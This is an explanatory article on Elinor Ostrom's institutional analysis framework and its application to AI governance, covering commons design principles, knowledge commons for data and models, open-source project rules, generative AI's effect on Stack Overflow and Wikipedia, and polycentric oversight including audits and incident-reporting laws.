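# Elinor Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework Applied to AI Governance

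## Ostrom's framework and the rules that shape a shared situation

The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is a general scheme for studying how people behave in shared situations. Analysts use it to examine how the rules people follow, the physical conditions they face and the community they belong to together shape their behaviour. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed it with colleagues at Indiana University from the early 1980s and applied it mainly to fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Ostrom shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. Other researchers have since applied the framework to software, scientific data and artificial intelligence (AI).

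In this literature, an institution is a set of shared rules and norms that structures repeated interaction. The everyday meaning is looser, and Ostrom (2010) complained in *The Institutional Analysis and Development Framework and the Commons* that scholars used the same word for jails, city councils and formal laws.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's cases

Much of this work began with a puzzle about common-pool resources, such as fish in a bay or water under a valley. It is hard to exclude users from these resources, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users of such a resource could not organise themselves to look after it.

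Hardin gave the best-known argument for that view in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the central passage of a 1968 essay. In his example, a pasture is open to all, and each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds of selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. Because his gain exceeds his loss, he adds the animal, then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

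Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described places where this had not happened, including mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. According to the study guide SuperSummary, these systems had lasted for at least 100 years, some for as many as 1,000, and in all of them the users did much of the monitoring themselves.

The model and the cases are compatible because they describe different arrangements. Hardin's pasture has no rules about who may use it or how much they may take, a condition later writers call open access. From here on, a commons means a way of governing in which a community shares a resource under rules. Hardin later accepted most of this. Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the most serious mistake in the original essay. But Hardin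 still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, and villagers who set and police their own grazing rules do not fit either label well.

Ostrom never rejected the prediction for open access. In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011), she wrote that field and laboratory research strongly support it where users cannot communicate and learn about each other's behaviour, or have no way to change the rules they face. The disagreement is over how often real users face those conditions.

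### Framework, theory and model

IAD is a framework, so it cannot settle that by itself. In Ostrom's usage, a framework lists the elements that any explanation of a situation has to consider and describes in general terms how they relate. A theory specifies which elements matter for a particular question and makes working assumptions about them. A model makes exact assumptions about a few variables and derives exact predictions from them.

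An analyst using the framework to study a fishery asks what the fishers know about the stock. Standard game theory assumes that they know everything relevant and maximise their own returns. A model based on that theory assigns numbers to the catch and its costs and predicts how much they will fish. Someone who doubts the prediction can drop the model and keep the framework, or replace the theory with one in which fishers make mistakes, learn from them and care about keeping promises. Ostrom preferred this second kind of theory for most uncertain, complicated settings.

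The framework alone makes no predictions, so no observation could refute it. The fair test is whether it helps analysts find causes they would otherwise have missed. Hardin's pasture, by contrast, is a model that works well for open access. It failed when people applied it to places that did not match its assumptions.

### The action situation and its rules

The framework centres on the action situation, in which actors hold positions and choose among actions. The situation also includes the information and control they have, the possible outcomes, and the costs and benefits. Three sets of conditions shape it. On an irrigation canal, the physical conditions include the slope of the land and the length of the dry season, the attributes of the community include how far the farmers trust one another, and the rules are those the farmers actually follow. The farmers' interactions produce outcomes,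 such as a harvest, a silted channel or a quarrel. People judge these outcomes, and their judgements feed back into the conditions. After a bad year, the farmers may change the rules or trust each other less.

The IAD framework describes social conditions in detail but groups all of nature into a single category. Ostrom reported that many ecologists found it of little use for this reason. She and her colleagues later built a larger framework for social-ecological systems to address the problem.

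The parts of the action situation come from game theory, where a theorist has to specify who plays, in what positions, with what moves, and so on. Ostrom and the economist Larry Kiser used those same parts to describe any action situation. Ostrom then reasoned that if a situation has seven parts, seven types of rule could act on it.

| Part of the situation | Rule type | What to ask in a fishery | If no such rule exists |
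|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Boundary | Who may fish here, and how does someone join or leave? | Every player holds the one position |
| Positions | Position | Is there a guard or a chair as well as ordinary members? | Only one position exists |
| Actions | Choice | Which nets are allowed, and in which season? | Any physically possible action |
| Information | Information | What must fishers disclose, and what must stay secret? | Players can know what all actions lead to |
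| Control | Aggregation | Does a fisher need anyone's agreement first? | Players act independently |
| Potential outcomes | Scope | Which waters or species are off limits? | Any physically possible outcome |
| Costs and benefits | Payoff | How large are the fines, and who imposes them? | Players keep what they can obtain and defend |

The last column follows the list of default conditions in McGinnis (2020), *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*. When all seven rules are missing, these conditions amount to open access and nearly describe Hardin's pasture. There is one kind of herdsman, who can add as many animals as he likes without consulting anyone, keeps what he gets, and understands where this will end.

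IAD treats rule-making as another action situation at a higher level. At the operational level, people act under the rules. At the collective-choice level they make those rules, and at the constitutional level they decide who may make rules and how. Ostrom's examples of the three levels are, in order, taking water from the tap, setting speed limits on local roads, and revising the provisions that give municipalities their authority. People often change level without noticing. A manager and an employee who stop in the middle of a job to agree on a better way of doing it have moved from the operational level to collective choice. The herdsmen in Hardin's model stay at the operational level, where they can add animals or hold back but have no way to meet and set a limit.

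The framework also distinguishes rules-in-form from rules-in-use. Rules-in-form are those written in laws, policies or charters. Rules-in-use are those that participants would cite to explain and justify their actions to one another, whether written or not. The two can differ. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) cites a comparison of three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated penalties on paper, but only the community that managed its forest successfully applied them strictly.

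Fieldwork on rules is slow because users may follow a rule without thinking of it as one, and a questionnaire will miss such rules. Researchers in an international forestry programme that Ostrom describes concluded that they could get reliable information only through repeated conversations at each site.

### A game with ten players

A small game shows how much hangs on each rule. It comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, who gave it to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Ten players share a pool of 100 units. Each takes some amount *x* from 0 to 10. Whatever remains triples in value, and the players split it equally. Each player therefore earns

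*x* + 3 × (100 − total taken) / 10

A player who takes one more unit gains 1 but loses 3/10, or 0.3, from his share of what remains. The net gain is 0.7 whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about his own earnings takes all 10. If everyone does this, the pool is empty and each player earns 10, compared with 30 if no one had taken anything.

A player who shows restraint alone is worse off for it. If the other nine take 10 each, the one who takes nothing earns 3. If the other nine take nothing, the one who takes 10 earns 37 and the others earn 27 each. This is Hardin's reasoning with the fractions filled in. It also specifies the group's loss, which the pasture story leaves vague. Each unit taken reduces the group's return by 3 and gives one member 1.

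The rules can be changed one at a time, starting with the payoff rule. If players face an expected fine of more than 0.7 for each unit they take, taking loses money at every level, so everyone takes nothing and earns 30, and nobody pays a fine.

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, which depends on the information rule. A fine of 1 is enough to deter taking if every unit taken is detected, but the fine has to exceed 1.4 if only half are detected and 7 if only a tenth are. Ostrom calls a set of rules a configuration because the effect of changing one rule may depend on the others. Detection also requires someone to keep watch. The ten players would together gain 200 from restraint, so they could afford a guard, but each would rather the others paid.

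Even without a fine, the boundary rule can stop players from taking units. If it admits only two players, each bears half of the shared loss. Taking a unit still gains a player 1, but his share of the loss is now 3/2, or 1.5, so he leaves the unit in the pool. Both players take nothing and earn 150 each, compared with 130 each if both took 10.

An aggregation rule would have the same effect. Suppose the ten players vote on a single amount, *x*, that all of them must take. Each then earns 30 − 2*x*, so even a completely selfish player votes for zero.

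Physical conditions matter as much as rules. If the remainder grew more than tenfold instead of threefold, ten selfish players would hold back even without rules. The example also assumes that players are selfish and don't communicate. Real groups often have norms of fairness, and in laboratory experiments, groups that can communicate generally do better.

### The eight design principles

The game shows that rules can save a shared resource, but it reveals little about which rules real communities have lived with for centuries. Ostrom and colleagues searched a large collection of case studies for specific rules that successful communities had in common, and found none. The communities did share more general features, and in 1990 Ostrom set out eight of them as design principles. Unlike the framework, these principles are findings about cases and can turn out to be wrong.

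Cox and colleagues checked Ostrom's principles against 91 later studies. They drew 77 cases from the detailed studies and, where the text allowed, coded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The table gives the number of successes among cases with and without each principle or part.

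| Design principle | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear definition of who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules on taking that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
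| 4a. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions, matched to the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick, cheap, local ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities do not challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Governance in several nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

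Every row shows the association Ostrom expected, and only the one for nested layers was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two rows on monitoring are the most instructive. Ten of the 42 cases with monitors failed, compared with one in 28 where the monitors answered to the users. In the first of two Nepalese forests, the users hired, paid and supervised their own guards. In the second, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber.

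These figures deserve some caution because the counts are small and each row rests on a different subset of cases, since many studies did not cover some of the principles. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments, although they deferred to the original researchers whenever their judgements conflicted. The larger problem is that the data cannot establish causation. A study of 95 forests in India found guards where the forests were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hire guards because a forest is in poor condition.

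Critics have mostly attacked the principles on theoretical grounds. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the nine abstract studies in the review averaged 2.33, against 3.85 for detailed case studies. The first principle was criticized most. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, have fuzzy, overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go, so fixed boundaries on a map would misdescribe them. Other critics argued that the list leaves out too much, notably the influence of outside markets, which can make users less dependent on the resource and so give them less reason to cooperate. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list is incomplete and argued that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it. McGinnis suggests that "good practices" might be a better name, since not every principle has to hold everywhere.

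Several scholars question whether Ostrom's principles, which she derived from local communities, hold for much larger systems, and this is the doubt that matters most for AI. The review did not test large systems. Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that the principles of proportional costs and benefits, participation, conflict resolution and nesting would apply to them, but this was a judgement, and they remained uncertain about scale.

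### A first mapping onto AI at work

In *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023, revised 2024), Morgan, Hashem and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the rule types to AI in hospitals. They considered the common proposal that a "human in the loop" should oversee an AI system and step in to prevent harm. Using all seven rule types, they described how clinical decisions are already overseen in the health service of England and Wales, and suggested where AI might disturb each type of rule.

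Several of the suggestions would be hard to reach by thinking only about one doctor using AI software. Under the boundary rules, doctors qualify by doing supervised work. If software takes over some of that work, the next generation may lack the experience to notice when the software goes wrong. Under the information rules, senior doctors check a decision by questioning the junior who made it, and the answers reveal how sure the junior is and why. An AI output may not offer the same clues and may add to information overload. The payoff rules reward senior staff for training juniors, but an individual clinician may have much less reason to spend time overseeing a new AI system. Under the position rules, the health service has graded many of its digital specialists as administrative or clerical staff, which makes them hard to keep, and few hold senior posts.

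The paper's title comes from its analysis of aggregation rules. Clinical decisions commonly emerge from a team, with a named consultant responsible and other professionals answerable for their own part. Morgan and colleagues conclude that "team in the loop" describes this better than the usual "human in the loop". This matters in practice because a safeguard that relies on one person's vigilance may leave out the cross-checking that currently catches mistakes.

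These ideas are still hypotheses. The paper does not examine a particular AI tool, follow a clinical team at work, compare hospitals with different rules, or measure whether any arrangement catches more errors. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the example high-level, saying that it applies one dimension of IAD, and asking for empirical research.

The paper sets out to map rules-in-use, but it draws mainly on published literature, including professional standards, training requirements and official guidance. Much of this material records rules-in-form. For example, a standard may require a doctor to review an AI system's recommendation. A researcher would have to spend time on the ward, as Ostrom's colleagues did in the forests, to learn whether a tired registrar on a night shift does more than click "accept".

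## Whether AI data, models and computing power can be governed as a commons

The fisheries and forests that Ostrom studied can be depleted, but a dataset remains available to others after one laboratory downloads it. The legal scholars Michael Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg therefore adapted IAD into the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework, which they apply to knowledge, a word they use broadly for data, software, science and creative works. They define a knowledge commons as community governance of the sharing, and often the creation, of such material.

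### How knowledge changes the framework

*The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) starts from the fact that people have to create knowledge before they can share it, whereas a lake exists before anyone fishes in it. A knowledge commons therefore has to organise production as well as use, and its contributors may work for pay, curiosity or standing among their peers. Using knowledge does not deplete it, so sharing it with outsiders is often valuable, and the community has to decide how open to be.

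Unlike a lake, knowledge has only the boundaries that people build around it, through secrecy, physical copies or legal devices such as patent claims. Producing it takes scarce inputs, such as time and money, and can bring scarce rewards, such as money and fame. Fishing villages grow up beside an existing bay, but the members of a knowledge commons often come together to make something, and they and their product then change each other. Madison (2024), in *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, counts the Wikipedia community itself among Wikipedia's key products.

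In IAD, physical conditions, community and rules are separate inputs to the action situation. GKC links the three, and what people do in the action situation can change the resource directly. Madison adds that IAD assumes individuals decide rationally, while GKC allows for the influence of history, stories and shared values. This is slightly unfair to Ostrom, who usually preferred more realistic assumptions.

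A researcher who uses GKC works through four clusters of questions:

- **Background.** What are the legal and cultural surroundings, and is this kind of resource patented, copyrighted or open by default?
- **Attributes.** What do members pool, how do they obtain it, and what skills and technology does it take? Who are they, how open is the group, and what are its goals and history?
- **Governance.** What are the action situations, the rules on joining and contributing, the sanctions and the informal norms? Who decides, how do they get that position, how do outsiders deal with the group, and which laws apply?
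- **Patterns and outcomes.** What do members and others gain, and what are the costs and risks?

*Governing knowledge commons in information science* (Uba and Sanfilippo, 2025) reviewed 45 articles from that field and found that knowledge commons served more often as a concept than as a tool of analysis. Some authors used the phrase for a library room with computers. Others identified a real commons but did not examine its rules, and few fully applied GKC, IAD or a similar theory. Sanfilippo has helped to develop GKC and so has a stake in its use, but the examples support the criticism.

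### A broken embargo on genetic data

Ostrom welcomed the adaptation in her 2010 reply to its first full version. She agreed that analyzing rules is more important when people have to produce the resource, and added that the legal relationship between producers and users is also more difficult in that case, giving a dispute over genetic data as an example.

Laura Bierut, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St. Louis, deposited data from a study of addiction in a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, as the terms of her grant required. Other scientists could analyse the data almost at once, but for 9 to 12 months only the depositing team could submit papers based on it. A researcher at Yale submitted a paper six months before this embargo ended, and a leading journal published it one month before the end, but the paper was retracted because of the breach.

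Bierut's team nearly lost the chance to publish first, which only one team can have, though nobody lost any data. The embargo was meant to protect that reward, but critics told *Science* magazine that it protected it poorly even when everyone obeyed. A team that had spent no time collecting data could prepare its analysis during the embargo and publish on the day it ended.

The research questions Ostrom drew from the case closely follow her rule types. They include who must deposit data and how soon, how long an embargo should last, how to monitor compliance, and whether to publicise breaches to damage offenders' reputations. Anyone who pools training data for AI has to answer much the same questions.

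### Five layers of AI

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the fullest argument that AI suits commons governance. It proposes communities as a third option, whereas most writing on AI governance assumes that either markets or states will be in charge. The paper divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation (such as benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models), and energy. It combines these layers with Ostrom's eight design principles to make a grid of 40 cells, then places ten recurring types of institution on it, including data cooperatives and public computing pools.

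The argument depends on Garrido-Merchán's claim that every layer is "subtractable" in some way that matters for governance, even when copying takes nothing away. For example, copying a dataset leaves it intact, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it use up labour.

That makes the test too easy to pass, because nearly everything people maintain takes labour, including a company's private database. Ostrom and her colleague Charlotte Hess had earlier done something similar by describing ideas, artefacts and facilities all as common-pool resources, which Madison criticised. The table applies the two tests in Ostrom's own, stricter definition to each layer.

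| Layer | Does use leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep users out? | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Only after release | Curation, documentation, hosting |
| Computing power | Yes | No | Processor time |
| Models | No | Only after release | Means to train the next version |
| Knowledge and evaluation | Usually not | Yes, once public | Maintainers' time, unspoiled test questions |
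| Energy | Yes | Not for metered electricity, often for groundwater | Grid capacity, cooling water |

Only groundwater, which some data centres use for cooling, clearly passes both tests. Ostrom had studied groundwater long before anyone applied her work to AI. Public benchmarks come close to passing. If developers train a model on a benchmark's questions, its score becomes a poor measure of its ability, and everyone who relies on the benchmark to compare models is worse off.

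Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, fail the first test. A million people can copy them without changing the original, so Hardin's reasoning about the pasture does not apply to them. A community can instead govern the work of making and documenting a model. Garrido-Merchán's main example is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a publicly funded supercomputer and released in 2022.

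Computing power is not a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense, because excluding users is easy. Two jobs cannot use the same processor time, but the owner of a data centre can meter every user and cut anyone off. A community may still govern computing power as a commons. Easy exclusion solves the problem of overuse that ruined Hardin's herdsmen, but the community must still settle who controls access. Garrido-Merchán calls the US National AI Research Resource, a plan to share computing power and data with researchers, a "quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, decide who gets how much.

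Whether data can be governed as a commons depends largely on the boundaries people set around it. Volunteers recorded their voices for Common Voice, a multilingual speech collection that anyone may use. LAION-5B, a huge open collection of images and captions, was just as accessible but left disputes over consent, provenance and harmful content unresolved. Openness can also conflict with community control. Under the CARE principles, which set out how Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, a community may restrict access to a collection that others want open.

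These differences weaken the case for applying the design principles to AI. The 77 cases that Cox and colleagues coded concerned natural resources such as forests and fisheries, and are not direct evidence about model weights or processor time. Madison warns against "premature reliance" on the principles for data. The grid is still useful as a checklist, since an empty cell may point to a rule nobody has thought about. Garrido-Merchán scores how developed AI institutions are in each cell, finds graduated sanctions and energy weakest, and describes the scores as a map, not a measurement.

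Garrido-Merchán also concludes that lasting AI commons span several layers, because each layer supplies functions that the others lack. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of institutional types, not a record of which institutions survived. Most of the AI examples are less than ten years old, far younger than Ostrom's cases.

### How an AI commons can fail

According to the paper, free-riding is harder to prevent in an AI commons than on a pasture, because taking is free while upkeep remains expensive. Garrido-Merchán argues that the well-resourced firms that gain most from a shared benchmark or library contribute least to maintaining it. Communities have few penalties short of exclusion, and even exclusion is largely impossible once model weights are public.

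Garrido-Merchán considers nominal openness, or "openwashing", the most important failure. A company may publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret and train it on computing power that no one else can afford. Outsiders can run and adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it and have no say in the next one. In the terms used here, this is open access to a finished product. It may be very useful, but no community governs the model or the resources used to build it.

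The first of the other three failures is that a well-run data cooperative may still depend on a few owners of computing power. The second is that a commons that tries to match the leading companies also takes on their energy use. The third is that collective decisions are slow and open to capture, for example where votes are weighted by the digital tokens a member holds. Madison adds that a commons can serve its members well while harming everyone else, as cartels do when they share knowledge effectively. The design principles do not address this danger.

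### Written rules in three software projects

Open source software offers firmer evidence, because projects write down many of their rules and keep every past version. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, used IAD to study PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three large software frameworks for building and training neural networks. They collected 109 documents, traced 1,754 recorded changes to them up to the end of 2024, and sorted the rules into 17 themes, each of which fitted one of Ostrom's seven rule types. They counted 265 substantive changes after excluding corrections, reformatting and similar edits.

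Rules for everyday work generally appeared first. Within about two years, the projects were documenting rules such as where to report a bug, how to submit code, how reviewers would check it and what standard it had to meet. Rules about roles, how to obtain them, and rewards mostly came later. The everyday rules also changed more often. The largest group of changes, 120 of the 265, refined the steps of an existing procedure.

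The three projects largely agreed on the kinds of everyday rules they needed but differed more on roles, entry and incentives. Paddle requires candidates for committer, a role with authority over the code, to have made high-quality contributions and been recommended by existing committers. PyTorch describes advancement as based on merit, with nomination or voting by peers. TensorFlow explains less clearly how someone becomes an approver but describes its special interest groups in detail. All three recognise contributors publicly, and Paddle also offers cash prizes and internships.

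These rules govern contributions, and almost none of them limits who may use the software. Many ration the attention of code reviewers. The projects discourage oversized submissions. PyTorch tells a reviewer who has asked for changes to look again within 24 hours of receiving them, and advises contributors to send a reminder after several days of silence because maintainers receive so many notifications. One would expect this pattern from GKC, with plentiful software that depends on reviewers' scarce time. The pay-off rules consist mainly of recognition and rewards, which fits Garrido-Merchán's view that sanctions are underdeveloped.

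PyTorch shows how far documents can take a researcher through the GKC questions.

| Cluster | What the documents show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A licence agreement sets the terms for outside code; PyTorch joined the Linux Foundation in 2022 | How far employers steer the work |
| Attributes | Members share code and documentation; roles include module maintainers and code owners | Who does most of the reviewing |
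| Governance | Peers nominate or vote on maintainers; large changes need a written proposal; questions and bug reports go to separate channels | Whether people follow these steps |
| Patterns and outcomes | An award recognises contributors | Whether the rules improve the code or keep people involved |

The right-hand column is mostly about rules-in-use, whereas documents record rules-in-form, often late. The governance document that PyTorch added in 2019 described maintainers, core developers and moderators in the present tense and named the people in those roles, which suggests that the structure already existed. Qiu and colleagues found similar signs in TensorFlow and warn that a rule may first appear in writing well after the practice began.

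This affects the study's main finding, "operation first, structure later". The finding may describe only the order in which projects wrote rules down, since a small founding team hardly needs a document to know who is in charge. Projects may also break rules they have written down. Busy reviewers, for example, may ignore the 24-hour rule. A researcher could check that rule against the dates of reviews, but checking most of the other rules would take interviews and meeting records. The study also cannot show which rules separate successful projects from abandoned ones, because all three of its projects are large and mature, with substantial corporate involvement.

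### What generative AI does to existing commons

AI developers have trained their models on much material that volunteers wrote for one another. The training leaves that material intact, but volunteers may stop adding to it. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) puts this risk of undersupply first among five open questions.

The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, to 25,566 in December 2024. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, cite a further fall of about 78% in the year to late 2025. If both figures are right, the site was getting about 5% as many new questions in late 2025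 as in November 2022.

AI may not be the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* calls AI an accelerant and points out that the site's owner laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023. But the layoffs came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show that the decline began before it. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, summarised in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), provides better evidence. It compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, and found a relative fall in activity of about a quarter within six months.

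Basic questions have declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to grade the difficulty of a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had dropped from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions shrank, so the number of advanced ones may still have fallen. Of every 100 Python questions asked in late 2022, about 15 were advanced. If Python questions fell as fast as the rest, only about five were asked three years later for every 100 asked then, and fewer than three of those were advanced.

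Some of this knowledge may have moved instead of disappearing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* suggests that people now do the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. This is still a loss for a commons, because nobody else can search a private chat. In IAD terms, a programmer with a bug chooses between posting a question and asking a chatbot. The chatbot is quicker, a public answer mostly benefits strangers, and Stack Overflow's rules cannot influence someone who never visits the site.

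Vincent and Pham call the result a "quasi-enclosure". Work that once went into public pools now goes into private ones, and AI companies offer the benefit back to the public as cheap, subsidised tools. They think users may well be better off for now, and that coding tools may draw in people who would never have contributed to a public site. They see the companies' control as the weakness, since a company can raise its prices or withdraw access whenever it likes.

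Communities and publishers can respond with boundary rules that restrict access. Garrido-Merchán reports that the supply of openly licensed data is shrinking as rights-holders restrict its use for AI training. Noroozian and colleagues warn that restrictions aimed at AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, could close off the open web more generally. Hosts have a real grievance, because serving pages costs money even though reading them doesn't use them up. But a rule that blocks crawlers may also block researchers and public archives, which can damage the openness the rule is meant to sustain.

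Wikipedia has held up better. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) analysed the English edition's editing history from 2001 to July 2025 and found short-term changes after ChatGPT's release, but little evidence that the release altered long-run trends in participation. Wikipedia may be losing readers, however. Vincent and Pham cite a Wikimedia report of an 8% fall in human page views.

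Wikipedia's communities have also made different rules about the same technology. After long, sometimes heated debate, English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block text written by large language models. On Korean Wikipedia, the WikiVault effort used a language model to expand articles. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) compares these with similar articles and finds that the edits made them about nine times as long in the first week and 2.6 times as long four weeks later. Page views had roughly doubled by then, though with a wide margin of error. Length and readership do not show whether the articles are accurate, so it is too early to say which community chose better.

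Both choices depend on people who will argue over rules and enforce them, and on English Wikipedia that group is shrinking. Reeves and colleagues found that participation in discussion and governance had declined relative to article writing, and that fewer editors were doing a growing share of the work. This trend began before generative AI, which now gives those editors more text to check.

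## Polycentricity and the many bodies that govern AI

The English and Korean editions of Wikipedia could treat language models differently because each edition's editors make many of their own rules. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and colleague, and two co-authors described American metropolitan areas as polycentric because they too had many centres of decision. Polycentricity means governance by several formally independent centres of decision that overlap and take one another into account.

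Polycentricity differs from decentralisation in that its centres of decision-making are independent. A health ministry that hands decisions to its regional offices has decentralised, but it can take those decisions back. Polycentricity also differs from fragmentation, in which the centres ignore one another. Ten towns that each run a fire brigade and never answer each other's calls are fragmented. They become polycentric when the brigades lend each other engines, share a training school or copy each other's methods.

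*Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) adds a third element to the definition by requiring that the centres' interactions produce a lasting social order that supports self-government. Including a good outcome in the definition is risky because a system that turned out badly would no longer count as polycentric, so nobody could show that polycentric governance had failed. The first two elements, many overlapping centres and mutual adjustment, are enough to identify a case, and its results can then be assessed separately.

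### What the police studies found

In the late 1960s, reformers proposed merging most police departments in US metropolitan areas, on the theory that one large department would do better than many small ones. Ostrom and her colleagues doubted this and studied police performance in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and 80 metropolitan areas. The most effective systems used small and medium-sized departments for patrols and emergency calls, and larger ones for training, forensics and radio communications. Systems in which large departments did everything performed no better and cost no less.

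The finding supports matching scale to task rather than always preferring small bodies. A small town can patrol its own streets but would struggle to keep a forensic laboratory busy. McGinnis adds that residents of the more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their safety and with relations between police and community. But he also expects such systems to have drawbacks, because organising many bodies takes effort and citizens may not know which official to blame when something goes wrong.

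In AI governance, a hospital can check how its own staff use a diagnostic tool, but testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes scarce specialists. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that when many organisations govern AI separately, each has to pay for its own machine learning experts.

### Is AI governance already polycentric?

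People who call AI governance polycentric may mean that it already is, or that it should be. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that it should be. They propose a federal system with checks and balances among people, states, companies and advanced AI systems, which they treat as a fourth kind of actor. They describe today's rules as an "incoherent patchwork", so they would presumably deny that AI governance is already polycentric.

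At the end of 2026, several independent and overlapping centres govern AI. The European Union has its AI Act. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models. Several leading developers have published safety policies under which a model's measured abilities trigger stricter safeguards.

The White House added a voluntary layer of AI governance in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The White House is also considering giving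 the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies hire the auditors, so the auditors may not be separate centres of governance. In the forest and fishery cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, monitoring worked best when the monitors were users or answered to the users as a group. An auditor who answers only to the company under inspection is in a weaker position to monitor it.

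Congress may add another centre of authority. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that three major proposals would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department. None of them would override stronger state laws, so federal and state authority would still overlap.

It is harder to tell whether these centres take one another into account. Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps.

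### Reporting the same failure to several authorities

Incident reporting is a hard test of this because one failure can involve several authorities within days. The table compares four legal duties to report.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
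| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours |

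If a fault in a general-purpose model causes a recruitment tool to discriminate against applicants in France and Spain, the tool's provider may have to report to authorities in both countries, and the model's developer to the AI Office. The Act provides for some of this overlap. National authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, and must tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights if those rights are at stake. Medical devices have their own reporting system, so Article 73 requires their providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

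On paper, then, the European centres take account of one another. But they do so because a common legislature required it, which is weaker evidence of mutual adjustment than if they had arranged it themselves. These are also rules-in-form, and only practice will show whether a Spanish inspector who receives a report contacts a French one.

The American states offer a better example. California's law lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, if one is created. New York's governor presented that state's law as building on California's, though neither state had authority over the other. The two states still set different deadlines, and none of the four provisions requires an authority to warn its counterparts across the Atlantic.

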